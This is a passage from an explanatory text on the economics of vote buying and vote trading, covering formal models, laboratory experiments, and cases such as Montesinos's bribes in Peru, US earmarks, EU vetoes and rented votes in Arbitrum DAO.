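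In one model, a leader needs q votes for a policy that every member opposes. The leader approaches each member at most once, with an offer to accept or refuse. When the leader promises payments that depend on the policy passing, the leader succeeds if and only if the policy is worth more to the leader than the q smallest losses combined. The votes then cost the leader almost nothing, unless the rule is unanimity.

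For example, suppose a policy is worth 12 to the leader, who needs two votes to pass it, and would cost members 1, 2 and 3 losses of 4, 6 and 9 respectively. The leader first approaches member 3, the strongest opponent. If member 3 refuses, the leader can still buy the other two votes for 4 + 6 = 10. The policy will pass either way, so member 3 accepts any payment that covers the loss from the policy passing slightly sooner.

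The leader then needs only one more vote and approaches member 1. Refusing would not help member 1, because the leader could buy member 2's vote for 6, so member 1 also accepts almost nothing. But if the leader had approached member 1 first and been refused, the leader would have had to pay 6 + 9 = 15 for the votes, more than the policy is worth. Member 1 could therefore have demanded 4.

The leader needs the money to make these threats credible, even though most of it stays unspent. The method resembles Dal Bó's in this respect, but it needs only simple offers, with no extra payment for decisive votes.

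Paying up front makes the leader stronger still. Suppose the policy is worth only 8 to the leader. Promises will not work, since the two cheapest votes cost 10. But the leader can pay member 1 four units immediately. Because the leader can't recover that money, spending up to 8 on one more vote is still worthwhile. Member 3 now expects the leader to buy member 2's vote for 6 if necessary and accepts almost nothing for their own, so the leader gets the policy for about 4.

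If the 4 units had been a promise, the leader would have had only 8 − 4 = 4 left to gain. Buying member 2's vote would no longer have been worthwhile, and member 3 could safely have refused.

The three members lose 19 in total. In this model, a policy worth more than 19 to the leader always passes, but so does one worth 11 if the leader can make promises, or 7 if the leader pays up front. Only unanimity limits the leader to policies that do more good than harm. Even under unanimity, a good policy may fail if part of its benefit goes to committee members who support it but do not contribute. In the committee of three with y as the default, a leader who gains 8 from x would not pay member 3 the necessary 15, although members 1 and 2 gain 20.

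### When losses and votes are hidden

Vote buyers rarely know exactly how much each member would lose from a decision. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024) look for the cheapest payments that guarantee a proposal passes when members' losses are private.

Suppose three members decide by majority, and each would lose between 0 and 1 if the proposal passes, with all amounts equally likely. The buyer offers each of them b for a "yes" vote. Members whose loss is below some cutoff c vote "yes", so each vote is decisive with probability 2c(1 − c), the chance that exactly one of the other two votes "yes". At the cutoff, the payment equals the expected loss from voting "yes":

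b = 2c²(1 − c).

The right-hand side reaches its maximum, 8/27, at c = ⅔. If the buyer offers slightly more than 8/27, no such cutoff exists and everybody votes "yes". The three offers total about 0.89. If the buyer paid only two members, both of their votes would be necessary, and the buyer would have to offer each of them 1 to be certain of winning. Paying more people is cheaper, as in Groseclose and Snyder's contest, but here it is cheaper because each vote is less likely to matter.

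The members lose 1.5 on average if the proposal passes. A buyer who gains 1 from it can therefore profitably buy a decision that does more harm than good, even without knowing who is most opposed.

Hiding the votes can raise the price again. *B-Privacy* (2025) studies bribery in votes where people have different weights. It compares how likely a vote is to change the result with how much it affects the voter's chance of receiving the bribe. Suppose a voter would lose 10 if a proposal passes and has a 5% chance of casting the decisive vote. The expected loss from voting "yes" is 0.5, so a buyer who can see the vote needs to offer only slightly more than that. If the published result reveals so little that voting "yes" raises the chance of payment by only 25 percentage points, the offer has to exceed 2. The higher price deters buyers with harmful proposals, but it can also stop a buyer whose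 proposal would do more good than harm.

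## What happens when members buy and sell votes among themselves?

Committee members can also trade votes with each other, without an outside buyer. In a market for votes, members sell their votes before the ballot and the buyers cast them. With promises contingent on the outcome, by contrast, all members kept their own votes. A vote is useful only if it can change the result, which depends on who holds the other votes. This complicates the hope of some economists that a market for votes would move influence to the people who value it most, as markets tend to do with goods.

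### Why there may be no market price

Suppose the three committee members trade votes at a single price. Member 3 needs one extra vote to pass y and would pay up to 15 for it, but a second would be useless.

No price makes the number of votes offered equal the number wanted. At a price between 10 and 15, members 1 and 2 both want to sell, but member 3 wants only one vote. Below 10, neither wants to sell the vote that defeats x, so member 3 finds no seller. If one of them did sell, the other's vote could no longer save x and its owner would accept any positive price for it, so there would again be two sellers and one buyer. Above 15, nobody wants to buy. At a price of zero, member 3 still wants a vote, but nobody gains by selling one.

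Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey (2012) point out in *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* that hiding the members' preferences does not help. Suppose the members know only their own preferences and think each of the others equally likely to favour x or y. With one vote each, a member gets their way 75% of the time. Buying a vote raises this to 100%, and selling one lowers it to 50%, so a vote is worth a quarter of what the member would gain by winning. Member 3 therefore buys at any price below 3.75, and members 1 and 2 sell at any price above 2.5. Every price is below 3.75 or above 2.5, so somebody always wants to trade. Once a member has two votes, the third is worthless and its owner tries to sell it too.

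### An organiser who buys all or nothing

One remedy is to have a "specialist" run the market. Philipson and Snyder (1996), in *Equilibrium and Efficiency in an Organized Vote Market*, show that such a market always has an equilibrium, and that any vote buying in it makes some members better off and none worse off.

In their review *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, Casella and Macé (2020) explain how the organiser achieves this. The organiser knows who belongs to the majority, sets the prices, and carries out a trade only if every majority member offers to sell. The majority members then share the money equally. The minority can therefore win only if its total gain exceeds the largest gain of any majority member multiplied by the number of majority members.

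In the committee of three, member 3 would have to pay members 1 and 2 at least 10 each, but values y at only 15. The deal in which member 3 bought a single vote for 11 is no longer possible, so x stands. If member 3 valued y at 25, they could pay each of the others 11 and keep 3.

The organiser also blocks some good trades. Suppose three members gain 1, 1 and 5 from one alternative and two members gain 4 each from the other. The minority's alternative has the larger total gain, 8 to 7, but the minority would have to pay 3 × 5 = 15 to get it.

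### A market that balances on average

Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey look for an equilibrium without an organiser. In their ex ante equilibrium, members may choose at random between buying and selling, and nobody can do better by changing their own order, given the price and everyone else's orders. The supply of votes has to equal demand only on average. If the actual numbers differ, a lottery decides who gets to trade, filling each purchase order completely or not at all.

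Suppose three members value winning at 10, 12 and 30. Each is equally likely to favour either alternative, and nobody knows the others' preferences. In equilibrium a vote costs 3. The first member offers to sell, the third tries to buy one vote, and the second is equally likely to do either. On average, demand and supply are both 1.5 votes.

The second member can leave the choice to a coin because both options are equally good:

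- A member who tries to buy competes with the third member for a single vote. Half the time they get it, which leaves 12 − 3 = 9. Otherwise the third member controls the decision and agrees with them half the time, which is worth 6. The average is 7.5.
- A member who offers to sell leaves the third member in control, which is worth 6, and has an even chance of making the sale at 3. The average is again 7.5.

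The same pattern holds in any committee with an odd number n of members. Everyone except the two members with the most at stake offers to sell. Each of those two either sells or tries to buy (n − 1)/2 votes, just enough for a majority. If the highest value is more than slightly above the second-highest, the price is

p = (second-highest value) / (n + 1).

Any trade therefore leaves one member with a majority of the votes, so the market works much like an auction for the right to decide alone. Buying fewer votes would be pointless, because another member could buy the rest and take control.

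### When the market does worse than a plain vote

Giving one member control of the decision helps the group only if that member cares far more than the others. In the example, the member with 30 gains control three quarters of the time and the member with 12 does so the rest of the time. Whoever is in control always wins and the others win half the time, so the members' average total is 38.75. Under plain majority voting, each member wins 75% of the time, for an average total of 39. The market would do better only if the highest value were above 32.

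The market does worse in larger groups. In a group of 101, majority rule gives each member about a 54% chance of getting their way. If one member controls the decision, the average chance is only 50.5%. Casella and colleagues prove that majority voting is better once the group is large enough. With 501 members, the market does better only if the highest value is at least about 20 times the average of all values except the top two. If values are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, the market is worse at every group size.

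They tested the theory in 2009 with students at Caltech, in four sessions with groups of five and four with groups of nine. Each participant had one vote and earned between 1 and 1,000 points if their side won. A computer randomly assigned each participant to a side. Participants then had two minutes to post offers to buy or sell votes, or to accept others' offers, a format called a double auction. The table shows the results for the eight sets of values.

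| Members | Two highest values | Other values | Predicted price | Estimated long-run price | Rounds in which one of the top two gained control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 957 and 903 | mostly low | 151–302 | 233 | 50% |
| 5 | 957 and 903 | mostly high | 151–302 | 242 | 40% |
| 5 | 753 and 501 | mostly low | 84–168 | 117 | 100% |
| 5 | 753 and 501 | mostly high | 84–168 | 162 | 60% |
| 9 | 957 and 903 | mostly low | 90–180 | 196 | 25% |
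| 9 | 957 and 903 | mostly high | 90–180 | 200 | 0% |
| 9 | 753 and 501 | mostly low | 50–100 | 136 | 15% |
| 9 | 753 and 501 | mostly high | 50–100 | 143 | 0% |

The lower end of each predicted range assumes that participants are indifferent to risk, and the upper end assumes that they will pay almost anything to avoid it. Prices started too high and fell with practice. Allowing for statistical error, prices were consistent with the prediction in six of the eight cases, all except the two groups of nine with lower stakes.

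Participants gained control less often than predicted, especially in groups of nine, where they had to buy four votes in two minutes. In groups of five, they gained control 62.5% of the time overall and 80% of the time in the last five rounds.

Compared with a plain majority vote, trading clearly reduced the group's expected earnings in all four cases where most values were high. Where most values were low, trading increased them, but the increase was statistically significant in only one of four cases.

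### Why the minority wins too often

Members usually know which side has the majority. Casella and Turban (2014), in *Democracy Undone. Systematic Minority Advantage in Competitive Vote Markets*, find an equilibrium for this case in which only the member who cares most on each side tries to buy votes. Each wants enough votes to control the decision alone, and everyone else sells, including the buyers' own allies, so the majority's larger numbers no longer help it.

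In the committee of three, members 1 and 2 are equally keen, so let member 1 be the potential buyer. The price of a vote is 5. Member 2 offers to sell, member 3 tries to buy one vote, and member 1 tosses a coin to decide whether to buy or sell. If member 1 sells, member 3 gets a vote and y wins. If member 1 tries to buy, it is only to keep an ally's vote from member 3, and members 1 and 3 have an even chance of getting it. So y wins 75% of the time, and the members get 16.25 in total on average instead of the 20 that x provides.

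No single member can gain by deviating from this equilibrium, but a coalition can. Member 1 gets 2.5 on average and member 2 gets 6.25. If they agreed to keep their votes, each would get 10, at least until member 3 again offered one of them 11.

The minority member who most wants to win also bids more aggressively, because without a trade the minority is sure to lose. If both sides' values come from the same distribution, the minority should win no more often than its share of the members. But when values are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, a single dissenter in a group of nine wins at least 33% of the time, when it should win at most 11%. In a group of 21, the dissenter wins almost 29% of the time, when it should win less than 5%. As the group grows, the minority's chance of winning approaches one half, however small its share.

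### Trade between two leaders

Allies cannot undercut one another if each side trades through a leader. *Vote Trading With and Without Party Leaders* (Casella, Palfrey and Turban, 2014) assumes that each leader knows what the decision is worth to their own side and acts in its interest. The majority's leader can refuse to sell, so the two leaders bargain like the buyer and seller in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, and some worthwhile trades fail.

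Suppose each side's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the minority's leader has a value of v and bids b, the other leader accepts with probability b, because that is the chance that the majority's value is lower than the bid. The expected gain is

b(v − b),

which is largest at b = v/2. The minority therefore gets its way only if its value is at least twice the majority's, which happens a quarter of the time instead of the ideal half. With equal sides, a tied vote goes to a coin toss, which again makes full efficiency possible.

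Casella and colleagues ran 16 laboratory sessions to compare leaders with an open market. Welfare in the table is a percentage of the highest possible total.

| | Minority should win | Minority predicted to win | Predicted welfare | Welfare without trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two leaders, equal sides | – | – | 100% | 75% |
| Two leaders, 3 votes against 2 | 50% | 25% | 94% | 75% |
| Open market, 3 members against 2 | 22.5% | 52.5% | 84.2% | 95% |

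Participants earned more than they would have without trade in all ten sessions with leaders, and less in all six open-market sessions. The losses also had the predicted causes. Leaders of unequal sides missed some worthwhile trades but made few harmful ones (4 out of 91), while the open market produced too many minority victories. Leaders of equal sides fell short of full efficiency because they failed to trade 21% of the time and the wrong side bought votes in 16% of their trades.

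The experiment makes trading through leaders look somewhat better than it would be in practice. Each leader's value was a single random number, chosen so that the minority would often have a reason to buy. If the leaders' values had been the sums of their members' values, with three members on one side and two on the other as in the open market, trade would have been predicted only about 10% of the time. Real leaders may also not know their members' values, or may keep the money.

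### Paying with votes on other issues

Logrolling, in which members trade votes for other votes instead of money, can also hurt people who take no part in a trade. In 1973 William Riker and Steven Brams gave an example with three members and six proposals. Each proposal is worth 3 to one member, 2 to another and −4 to the third. All six pass by two votes to one, and each member gets 2 in total.

Any two members can then agree to defeat two proposals. Each gives up a proposal worth 2 to get rid of one worth −4, and so gains 2. The third member loses two proposals worth 3 each. If all three pairs do this, each member gains 2 twice and loses 6 once. All six proposals fail, and everyone ends up with 0 instead of 2.

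In *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*, Casella and Palfrey (2018) model a committee whose members exchange the votes themselves. A group trades only if an immediate vote afterwards would leave all its members better off. An allocation of votes is stable if no group can make another such trade. They prove that some sequence of trades always leads to a stable allocation. If every possible trade has some chance of happening, the committee is certain to reach one eventually.

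If only pairs can trade, and they exchange no unnecessary votes, trading always ends. In a typical trade, each member gives up a vote on an issue they care less about for one on an issue they care more about. Members can make only a finite number of these improvements.

The committee of three had no stable result when members could pay each other money. When they trade votes instead, members who have given away their vote on an issue can no longer use it to overturn the result. But this kind of stability is easy to achieve. An allocation in which one member holds a majority of the votes on every issue is also stable. If groups of any size can trade, a stable result at least cannot be worse for everyone than some other result. In Riker and Brams's example, all three members would agree to reverse their trades.

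A more demanding standard is the Condorcet winner, the combination of results that beats every other combination in a majority vote. If one exists, it must be the result without any trading, because in any other combination a majority would prefer to reverse at least one issue. Trading can therefore only lead away from it or back to it. Casella and Palfrey show that trading always ends at the Condorcet winner, if there is one, with three voters or two issues, but not in general.

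In one counterexample, five members vote on three proposals. The Condorcet winner is to pass all three, which gives members 1 to 5 payoffs of (2, −2, −1, 1, 5). After three trades between pairs of members, only one proposal passes and the payoffs are (4, −7, 1, −1, 4). Members 2, 4 and 5 would all prefer the original result, but no group can make a further trade that benefits all its members.

In the laboratory experiments in *Trading Votes for Votes* (Casella and Palfrey, 2021), votes moved towards stable allocations, and participants ended up with roughly the votes the model predicted. According to Casella and Macé, more than two thirds of the allocations at which trading stopped were stable. But an earlier version of the study, from 2017, reported only weak support for the sequence of trades in the model. Many trades had no effect on the result. Participants collected votes on the issues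 they cared about most even when they did not need them, perhaps as insurance against later trades by others.

### Quadratic voting

Under quadratic voting, members buy votes from whoever runs the election instead of from each other. Buying v votes costs v² units of money, and each member gets back the average of what the others paid.

Suppose each vote raises a member's chance of winning by p. A member who values winning at u then chooses v to maximise puv − v², which gives

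v = pu/2.

Members buy votes in proportion to what they have at stake, so the alternative with the larger total value wins. If p is 0.2 in the committee of three, members 1 and 2 buy 1 vote each, member 3 buys 1.5, and x wins by 2 to 1.5.

The rising price gives people a reason to collude. Member 3 pays 1.5² = 2.25 for 1.5 votes. If a fourth person who does not care about the decision bought half of those votes, the two would pay 1.125 in total. If they spent the original 2.25 between them, they could buy about 2.1 votes, and y would win. Casella and Macé warn that this temptation could damage public trust. Glen Weyl, one of the method's main proponents, has argued that some older payment schemes are more vulnerable to collusion.

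The calculation also assumes that everyone has the same p. This is roughly true in large groups under some conditions, but voters may disagree about how much a vote matters. In an experiment by Jacob Goeree and Jingjing Zhang, quadratic voting clearly raised welfare compared with majority rule, and 90% of the groups chose it after trying both.

### Can trading votes improve on majority rule?

Casella and Macé conclude that neither vote markets nor logrolling has effects "that are both positive and robust". Trading can help, but usually only under special assumptions. One such assumption is that power is proportional to votes, so a side with 60% of the votes gets 60% of the influence instead of complete control, and no single vote is decisive. Dimitrios Xefteris and Nicholas Ziros showed in 2017 that under this rule, trading leaves everyone at least as well off on average if preferences are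 private and both sides start from symmetrical positions. They found that trading can still do harm when preferences are known.

The review is more favorable to letting members move their own votes from one issue to another, without trading with anyone. In simulated elections based on a survey of about 600 Californians on four ballot propositions, two such methods captured between 80% and 99% of the possible welfare. These methods help only if the group has several decisions to make.

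For a single decision, binding promises like those in Lazrak and Zhang's model do better than a vote market. They make x certain to pass in the committee of three, whereas x passes only a quarter of the time in the open vote market. But a sale of votes needs less enforcement because it is complete as soon as the votes change hands.

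## What do experiments and real committees show?

Whether a decision is stable depends on what every alternative is worth to every member, and outsiders rarely know these values in a real committee. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets them by giving each participant a sheet that shows how much money they will earn from each alternative. The group then talks and votes. The experimenter can work out beforehand whether the game has a core and, if it does, compare the core with the group's choice.

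### How often do committees find the core?

The early committee experiments did not allow side payments. Without them, the core is the set of alternatives that no majority would exchange for another, such as x in the committee of three before member 3 can pay anyone.

Fiorina and Plott (1978), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, compared the choices of laboratory committees with predictions from economics, sociology, political science and game theory. The core consistently predicted best. When there was no core, the choices were less erratic than some theorists had expected. Committees also behaved quite differently when the stakes were high than when they were low, which is a reason to distrust experiments with token rewards.

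*Some Experimental Ambiguities with Respect to the Core* (McKelvey and Ordeshook, 1979) describes a game in which the core predicted outcomes much less accurately. Five players decided which of five bills to pass, and any majority could settle a bill permanently by signing a card. In one version, the players earned or lost the following amounts for each bill that passed, and nothing for a bill that failed.

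| | Bill A | Bill B | Bill C | Bill D | Bill E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 10 | −2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Player 2 | −2 | 10 | 5 | −5 | −4 |
| Player 3 | 4 | −8 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Player 4 | −8 | 4 | −3 | −5 | 8 |
| Player 5 | −5 | −5 | −4 | −10 | −4 |

The core outcome is to pass only C and E, which gives the players (10, 1, 13, 5, −8). But players 1 and 2 can each gain 8 by trading votes. If player 2 supports A and player 1 supports B, A passes with player 3's help and B passes with player 4's. The payoffs become (18, 9, 9, 1, −18), and the total falls from 21 to 19. Players 3, 4 and 5 are a majority and would all like to reverse the trade, but they cannot reopen the two bills under the rules.

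In 42 trials of this game and its variants, the committee chose the core 19 times (45%). Making the trade between players 1 and 2 unattractive raised the number of core choices only from 4 in 14 to 6 in 14. McKelvey and Ordeshook then kept the same preferences but asked the players to choose among 26 complete packages of bills, and all seven committees chose the core. Players who had to compare whole packages were apparently less tempted by deals over a pair of bills.

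This explanation did not cover a second game, in which five players chose one of 14 alternatives. Committees picked the core in 60% of 30 trials, although it would have been stable once reached. The rate was 75% when players saw only their own rankings and 43% when they saw everyone's. Most of the failures ended at the same rival alternative, which three players ranked high. Only two alternatives could beat it, and both needed the votes of one particular group of three players, one of whom had little to gain from the change. McKelvey and Ordeshook also suspected that some players did not push for the core because they expected another majority to overturn it too.

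Committees don't necessarily move closer to the core with practice. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited*, Sauermann (2016) took two sets of preferences from Fiorina and Plott's experiments and had each committee make a series of decisions. Over time, the results moved away from the core, and whether a core existed made no noticeable difference. One possible reason is that people who meet repeatedly can take turns or reward each other later, which the core of a single vote doesn't account for. Ali and Liu's theory allows for many such arrangements.

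### Bargaining over money without a core

An empty core appears to matter more when people bargain over money. Aivazian and Callen, whose example of two factories and a laundry started the dispute with Coase, later tested this in a laboratory with McCracken. *Experimental Tests of Core Theory and the Coase Theorem* (2009) compared games with and without a core, and varied how clearly the rules defined each player's initial property rights.

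Without a core, groups cycled among proposals significantly more often and made significantly more agreements that left everyone worse off than necessary. Both problems were especially common when property rights were unclear. Coase had expected the parties to foresee what they would lose through endless renegotiation and settle. The participants did so less reliably than he hoped, although this does not mean that bargaining always went wrong.

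Bar-Gill and Engel (2016), in *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights*, found that property rights had only a limited effect on efficiency, which seems to contradict this. But they studied two-person bargaining, where the core is never empty. With three or more people, a clear right can remove a coalition's power to break an agreement, as member 3's veto does in the committee of three.

### Do vote buyers pay for more than a majority?

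In *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, Fehrler and Schneider (2019) tested Groseclose and Snyder's theory that the first of two vote buyers should often pay more members than a bare majority. In the main version, 82 students at two Zurich universities played in pairs as rival buyers. A committee of seven computerised members decided by majority, and each member voted for whichever side offered the better deal. Winning was worth 300 points to the first buyer. The second buyer saw the first buyer's offers before making any, and buyers paid only the members who voted for them.

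The members started out opposed to the first buyer, either slightly (0.5 points each) or strongly (19.5 points). The table compares the first buyer's predicted and average behaviour.

| Members' opposition | Value of winning to the rival | Members offered money: predicted / observed | Total offered: predicted / observed | First buyer won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 12 | 7 / 5.6 | 25 / 69 | 80% |
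| Strong | 12 | 4 / 4.9 | 128 / 149 | 73% |
| Slight | 60 | 7 / 6.3 | 109 / 126 | 66% |
| Strong | 60 | 6 / 3.8 | 238 / 141 | 49% |
| Strong | 180 | 0 / 0.7 | 0 / 18 | 0% |

The first buyer should have won every time in the first four cases and given up in the last, where a secure majority would have cost more than 300. Students bought supermajorities and generally paid fewer members when opposition was strong. They also spent far too much in the easiest case.

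In the fourth and hardest case, a secure majority cost 238, leaving a profit of 62, but about a third of the first buyers offered nothing. Those who won ended up with about six votes on average, as predicted. As in the laboratory markets for votes, the theory predicted the direction of most changes better than their size.

Under the theory, every paid member should also be equally expensive for the rival to win back. In the first four cases, between 85% and 100% of the offers that Fehrler and Schneider examined met this standard. But all seven members had the same preferences in those cases, so students only had to offer everyone the same amount. In two further cases, three members leaned towards the first buyer and four leaned the other way. Meeting the standard then required unequal offers, and only about a third of the students' offers met it. Many students probably chose equal payments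 for simplicity.

Some rivals wanted to win even at a loss. In 36% of the cases where the rival won when the theory predicted it would lose, it had bid more than the victory was worth. This makes a majority harder to protect than the theory assumes, since a rival willing to overpay by one point can defeat an offer calculated to be just large enough.

Groseclose and Snyder's fixed order of moves gives the second buyer an advantage. When another 80 students played with simultaneous offers, the buyer with the prize of 300 won more often in every case, including 48% of the time in the last one. The buyers also spread their money less evenly. The theory's predictions for a fixed order explained 10% of the variation in the number of members offered money in the five cases above, down from 42%. A simpler version with three committee members and 112 students gave broadly similar results.

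Because the committee members were computer programs, the experiment tests only the buyers. Real members could hold out for more, refuse to sell, or agree among themselves to reject both offers.

### What a voting record leaves out

Outside the laboratory, people who make secret payments try to leave no evidence, so most known cases are deals that somebody exposed or that the rules allow openly. These may differ from the deals that stay hidden. Casella and Macé note that rigorous data on vote trading are hard to collect, so researchers must look for indirect evidence.

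Even when a payment is public, researchers cannot be sure it changed a vote, because they don't see how the member would have voted without it. A leader with few favours to give will offer them to members who are close to agreeing, and some of those would have agreed anyway.

Observers can also make the opposite mistake and wrongly conclude that a payment had no effect. In the committee of three with binding promises, members 1 and 2 pay member 3 ten units, and member 3 still votes for y. The recorded vote is two to one for x, exactly as it would be if nobody could pay. But without the payment, member 3 could have bought a vote and overturned x.

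### The price list of Vladimiro Montesinos

Vladimiro Montesinos ran Peru's intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s and bribed officials across much of the state. He kept receipts, made some recipients sign contracts, and filmed many of the meetings. McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, used these records and court and congressional evidence to compile the amounts he paid from 1998 to 2000.

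| Recipients | Typical monthly payment | Estimated monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000–$10,000 | about $250,000 |
| Members of Congress | $5,000–$20,000 | under $300,000 |
| The three largest private television channels | $500,000–$1.5 million each | over $3 million for all channels |

The totals are rough, especially for judges. They also leave out favours such as jobs, promotions, help in lawsuits and government advertising.

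McMillan and Zoido take the prices as a sign that Montesinos feared television more than Congress or the courts. The number of people he needed may have mattered too. In Congress he needed only a majority, so he could replace a member who asked for too much. But any one large channel could expose him, so he needed them all. This effectively gave each channel a veto, for which the theory of vote buying predicts a high price. Prices also depended on bargaining. One congresswoman got $50,000 a month after three weeks of negotiations in which her husband, a mayor, advised her.

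The money came from the intelligence service's secret budget, the military, the interior ministry, state contracts and illegal businesses. Most payments depended on what the recipient did, not on the result of a particular vote. For example, a congressman who joined Fujimori's party in April 2000 promised in writing to stay for the full five-year term and take instructions from Montesinos. Channel 2's contract gave Montesinos control of its news programmes for $500,000 a month.

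Five members of Fujimori's own party in Congress also received $20,000 a month each, as much as many of the opposition members who switched. In Lazrak and Zhang's model, such payments would protect against rival offers to lukewarm supporters. McMillan and Zoido suggest another reason: Fujimori had entered politics without a party and had to build one.

No court would have enforced these deals, so Montesinos paid in monthly instalments, which gave recipients a reason to keep cooperating. Each side could also ruin the other by talking, and the tapes proved that the recipients had taken the money. Each month, Channel 2 had to hand over a letter of credit for the same amount as its payment, and Montesinos would destroy the letter once the channel had done its part. The threat of force backed all of this. When an earlier owner of Channel 2 broadcast reports about the intelligence service, the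 government stripped him of his citizenship.

The arrangement broke down in September 2000, when Channel N broadcast a tape of Montesinos paying an opposition congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. Montesinos had not bothered to bribe Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of subscribers. Fujimori's government fell three and a half months after the election that the bribes had helped it win. The tapes that had kept recipients loyal became evidence against those involved, and prosecutors charged about 1,600 people. The tapes are also why researchers know so much about this case.

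### Local projects in the US Congress

Earmarks are legal, and their recipients usually advertise them. Evans (2004), in *Greasing the Wheels*, argues that congressional leaders use earmarks to pass broader policies that would otherwise fail, and consider them worth the cost. One of her examples is the committee chairman Dan Rostenkowski. Advocates of clean government disliked his methods, but many applauded the tax code those methods helped pass.

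An experiment with the same title, *Greasing the Wheels* (Christiansen, 2015), only partly supports this argument. Participants divided a common budget between local benefits and a public good. In theory, a stronger taste for local benefits can lead to more spending on the public good, because members hold out for it. Some participants did hold out, but average spending on the public good did not change. Participants' dislike of inequality limited how much the proposer could keep, but this did not always increase spending on the public good.

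Congress stopped using earmarks in 2011 and brought them back in 2021 with limits on the total and a requirement to publish each request. Congress pays for them from the federal budget, and members get their projects if the bill becomes law, however they voted. In December 2022, only nine House Republicans voted for the annual spending bill, although more than a hundred had requested projects.

The Senate passed President Trump's tax and spending bill on July 1, 2025 by 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie. Republican leaders had added several concessions for individual senators, written as general provisions instead of earmarks. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska obtained a larger tax deduction for whaling captains and temporary relief for her state from new food-aid costs. She voted for the bill but said she did not like it. Leaders also doubled a fund for rural hospitals, a cause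 of Susan Collins of Maine, to $50 billion. Collins voted against the bill, but the fund stayed in it.

The bill became law three days later. The provisions Murkowski had won in its text were as safe as any other law, but a concession that depended on the government's interpretation was less safe. She and others had secured an easier deadline for wind and solar projects to qualify for tax credits. Within a week, Trump ordered the Treasury to tighten its definition of when a project has begun, a change House conservatives had sought. Murkowski said she felt cheated, but the bill had already passed, so she could no longer use her vote to enforce the bargain.

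### Vetoes in the European Union

Some decisions of the European Union need the consent of every government. In 1985, Greece threatened to block the entry of Spain and Portugal unless the other members agreed to new development aid for Mediterranean regions. They agreed to pay for it from the common budget, with Greece, Italy and southern France as the main beneficiaries. Greece then let the enlargement go ahead, and both countries joined in January 1986. The threat worked because Greece could refuse until the others had committed the money, and could not expel the new members once they had joined.

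The Hungarian case is less clear because the timing fits two explanations. On December 13, 2023, the European Commission released about €10 billion that it had withheld from Hungary over the independence of its courts. The next day, the governments agreed to open membership talks with Ukraine after Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, left the room so that the others could decide without him. The Commission said that Hungary had qualified for the money by reforming its courts. Many members of the European Parliament thought it was a payment for Orbán's cooperation, and the Parliament took the Commission to court.

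If it was a payment, it bought very little. That same night, Orbán blocked €50 billion in aid for Ukraine, and he did not agree to it until February 1, 2024. Membership talks also require unanimous consent at many later stages, and Hungary was still blocking progress at the end of 2025. A payment for one vote does not bind a government that can veto the next one. Greece, by contrast, had to consent to Spain and Portugal's entry only once.

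### Votes for rent on a blockchain

Vote buying takes place openly in some decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, whose members vote with digital tokens. In the DAO of Arbitrum, a network for transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, token holders can lend their votes to a platform called LobbyFi, which sells them to the highest bidder or at a set price. According to *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance*, such platforms give buyers immediate influence and let passive holders earn money from votes they would not otherwise use.

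In April 2025, a user called hitmonlee.eth paid LobbyFi 5 ETH, about $10,000, for the votes of 19.3 million tokens in Arbitrum DAO. CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO* reported that the tokens were worth over $6.5 million and gave the buyer more votes than some of the DAO's best-known delegates. The buyer used the votes to support Joseph Schiarizzi's candidacy for a committee that oversees the DAO. According to blocmates' *Arbitrum DAO Governance Faces Scrutiny Following Vote Delegation via LobbyFi* (2025), the votes helped him win a seat that came with a reward of 66 ETH, about 13 times what the buyer paid.

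Each vote cost about a twentieth of a cent, while a token was worth about 34 cents. A small holder is very unlikely to change the result, so almost any payment makes lending worthwhile, even if the decision lowers the value of all the tokens. The neighbours who sold their votes to the developer for a cent each were in a similar position. A buyer who rents votes doesn't have to own the tokens, so he can avoid the loss if their value falls.

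The buyer paid for votes in one election, whether or not the candidate won. The deal needed no promise about later behaviour, because the platform controlled the votes it had sold. The winner could serve for a year, but anyone with a few thousand dollars could buy votes in the next election.

Digital Money Box's *Lobby Finance Vote-Buying on Arbitrum Raises Alarms Over DAO Security* reported that Schiarizzi himself criticised the system, saying that nobody should be able to take $10,000 of value from the organisation by paying $1,000. The Arbitrum Foundation opened a public debate about what to do. In its *DAO Discussion*, one group of delegates defended open platforms, arguing that members had been able to see who bought votes in this election, and for whom. A ban could push the same trades into private deals, where members could not know whom to hold responsible.
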